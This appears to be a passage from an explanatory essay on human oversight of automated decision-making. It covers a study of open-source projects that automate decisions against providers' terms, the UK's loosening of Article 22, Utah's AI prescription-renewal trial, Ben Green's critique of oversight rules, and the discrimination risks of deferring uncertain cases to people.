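Companies that supply AI models also set their own rules. OpenAI's terms, for instance, prohibit the "automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review". In *Machine Learning in the Wild*, Arshid, Bifolco and colleagues (2026) checked whether open-source developers follow such terms. They searched GitHub for Python projects in 16 fields, including healthcare, finance and autonomous driving, and found 173 that used a popular library for running models. They read the code to see what each program did with the model's output.

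In 45 of the 173 projects, the model's output was used to make a decision. Of these, 36 were fully automated and 9 involved a person. One driving program passed a model's output directly to the throttle and brake. A medical program paused after each image-based diagnosis until a health professional confirmed or rejected it.

Most of the 45 projects processed the model's output before using it, but often only to format it or check it against fixed rules. Only seven instances of this processing used a minimum confidence level.

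Arshid and colleagues concluded that 25 of the 45 projects may have breached a provider's terms, including 14 that used OpenAI's models. Some of these breaches are doubtful. In its terms, Google tells users not to *rely* on Gemini for medical or financial advice, which is closer to a warning than a requirement for human review. The researchers also counted 20 projects that only make recommendations, which a person may well read before acting.

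The study can't show how many people these programs affect, because a project published on GitHub may have no users. Arshid and colleagues overstate the law when they class all 45 programs as high-risk under the AI Act and write that the Act requires a human in the loop. They chose projects by keywords such as "blockchain" and "drones", but the Act classifies systems by their intended use. Article 14 usually requires that a person be able to intervene, without requiring them to approve each decision.

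Even a clear breach may have little consequence. A provider can cut off a developer's access if it notices, but a patient harmed by the program is not a party to the contract. If the developer runs a downloaded model on their own computer, the provider may never find out.

### Laws that let the machine decide

Some governments are loosening their rules. The United Kingdom kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. British organisations may now automate significant decisions by default (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, *Unequal Uncertainty*, 2026), but they must tell people about such decisions and let them respond, contest the outcome and obtain human intervention. The old restrictions still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, so the change gives platforms more freedom than hospitals.

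These safeguards apply only if a decision had no "meaningful human involvement", a term the government has the power to define. A company can therefore avoid them by adding a reviewer. If that reviewer merely approves what the software recommends, the person affected might lose the safeguards without getting a real human decision.

In January 2026 Utah began a trial in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The FDA had already allowed software to make a diagnosis alone, but prescribing is normally reserved for licensed professionals, so Utah had to waive some of its own rules. The trial covers only renewals, for about 190 common drugs. It excludes injections, drugs for attention deficit disorder, and painkillers with a risk of abuse. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI handles that class alone.

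That check can detect common faults but not rare ones. If doctors found no serious mistakes in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. Renewals are a sensible place to start, because a doctor has already chosen the drug and the patient has taken it. The main danger is a change since the last prescription, such as a pregnancy or a new medicine, which the AI can consider only if the patient reports it or it is in the records.

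### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies public policy at the University of Michigan, argues that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Green (2021) examined 41 policies on governments' use of algorithms, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. His argument has four steps:

1. The policies assume that people can recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes.
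2. Research suggests that people often can't. They accept wrong advice, reject good advice and don't reliably improve when they get explanations.
3. A rule that requires oversight therefore makes a faulty algorithm look safe, and gives an agency an excuse to adopt it without fixing it.
4. When the algorithm harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

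In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled that judges passing sentence could consider the score from COMPAS, a program that rates how likely an offender is to commit another crime. The score could not be the only basis for the sentence, and it had to come with five written warnings about the program's limits. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that the warnings make judges sceptical, because judges have little ability to evaluate the program and tend to anchor on a number once they see it.

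Green has also applied the second step to account bans. In 2025 he told the *Financial Times* that people who oversee automated decisions such as Gmail bans have many cases and little time (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

Experiments with AI advice only partly support the second step, because people who were better than the AI at a task usually improved on its results. The third step also depends on what an agency would do without the rule. If the agency would drop the algorithm, the rule does harm by making adoption easier. If it would use the algorithm without a human check, even a weak reviewer may prevent some errors.

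Green proposes instead that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. For example, a benefits office could test its oversight by giving staff old cases with known outcomes, including some that the algorithm got wrong, and counting how many of the algorithm's errors they corrected and how many of its correct answers they wrongly changed.

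This is a better standard than requiring only that a reviewer be present. But a small agency may not be able to afford such a study, and the results may no longer hold once the vendor updates the model. Reviewers may also be more alert in a test than after a year in the job, so the agency would have to repeat the study with errors hidden among real cases.

English law requires public bodies to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software they use is biased by race or sex. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had broken this equality duty in its use of facial recognition, without requiring proof that the software was biased. The duty begins when a public body buys the software, but private companies have no equivalent duty.

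### The right to be heard

Defenders of human review can accept much of Green's evidence and still want a person involved, because review has purposes other than accuracy. Someone who loses an account or a benefit should be able to explain facts the system never had, such as that a hacker had used the account. They should get reasons they can dispute, and somebody should have to answer for the result. The Council of Europe and the UN's expert on freedom of expression have called for human review of moderation decisions as a matter of human rights. Green himself sets out the argument for human discretion, which lets officials depart from a rigid rule when applying it to an unusual case would be unjust.

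This defence supports human review of appeals more strongly than human review of every first decision. A language model could also take in an explanation and write out reasons, perhaps more thoroughly than a rushed employee, but it can't be held responsible, and its written reasons may not be what produced the decision. A human reviewer without time or authority would be little better.

### When only uncertain cases go to a person

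Giving human review to some people and not others can itself be unlawful. Sargeant and colleagues examine a common design in which a decision-maker sees the model's prediction only if the model is sufficiently certain, and otherwise decides without it. They measure uncertainty by entropy,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

where p is the model's estimated probability of, say, a borrower repaying a loan. H is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when p is 50%. A threshold of 0.72 would withhold nearly every prediction between 20% and 80%.

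Models tend to be less certain about groups with few examples in the training data. Suppose a lender's model is uncertain about 10% of majority applicants and 30% of minority applicants, and loan officers decide the uncertain cases. Minority applicants would then be three times as likely to face a slower decision that depends on which officer they get.

Under Britain's Equality Act, this could be indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The lender could defend the rule as a proportionate way to reduce errors, but would need evidence that people do better on the uncertain cases and that less discriminatory methods would not work. Sargeant and colleagues think it legally safer to show every prediction and add a warning to the uncertain ones, because everyone then goes through the same process. They leave open whether this approach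 leads to better decisions.

Their examples are loans and reoffending, but the argument changes in medicine, where a patient whom a model defers to a specialist may get better care than one it clears on its own. If so, the patients it does not defer are at a disadvantage. In the Thai eye clinics, however, deferral meant that patients had to make another journey. A court would have to look at how deferral affects people in each setting.

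Like other advisory uses, the proposed warning does little for a hospital or platform that is short of staff. Sargeant and colleagues also mention the option of setting a different threshold for each group. This might equalise the rate of deferral, but it would treat people differently because of their race or sex. That could amount to direct discrimination, for which British law allows almost no justification. If the model is uncertain because it lacks data, collecting more training data from the under-represented group avoids both problems.
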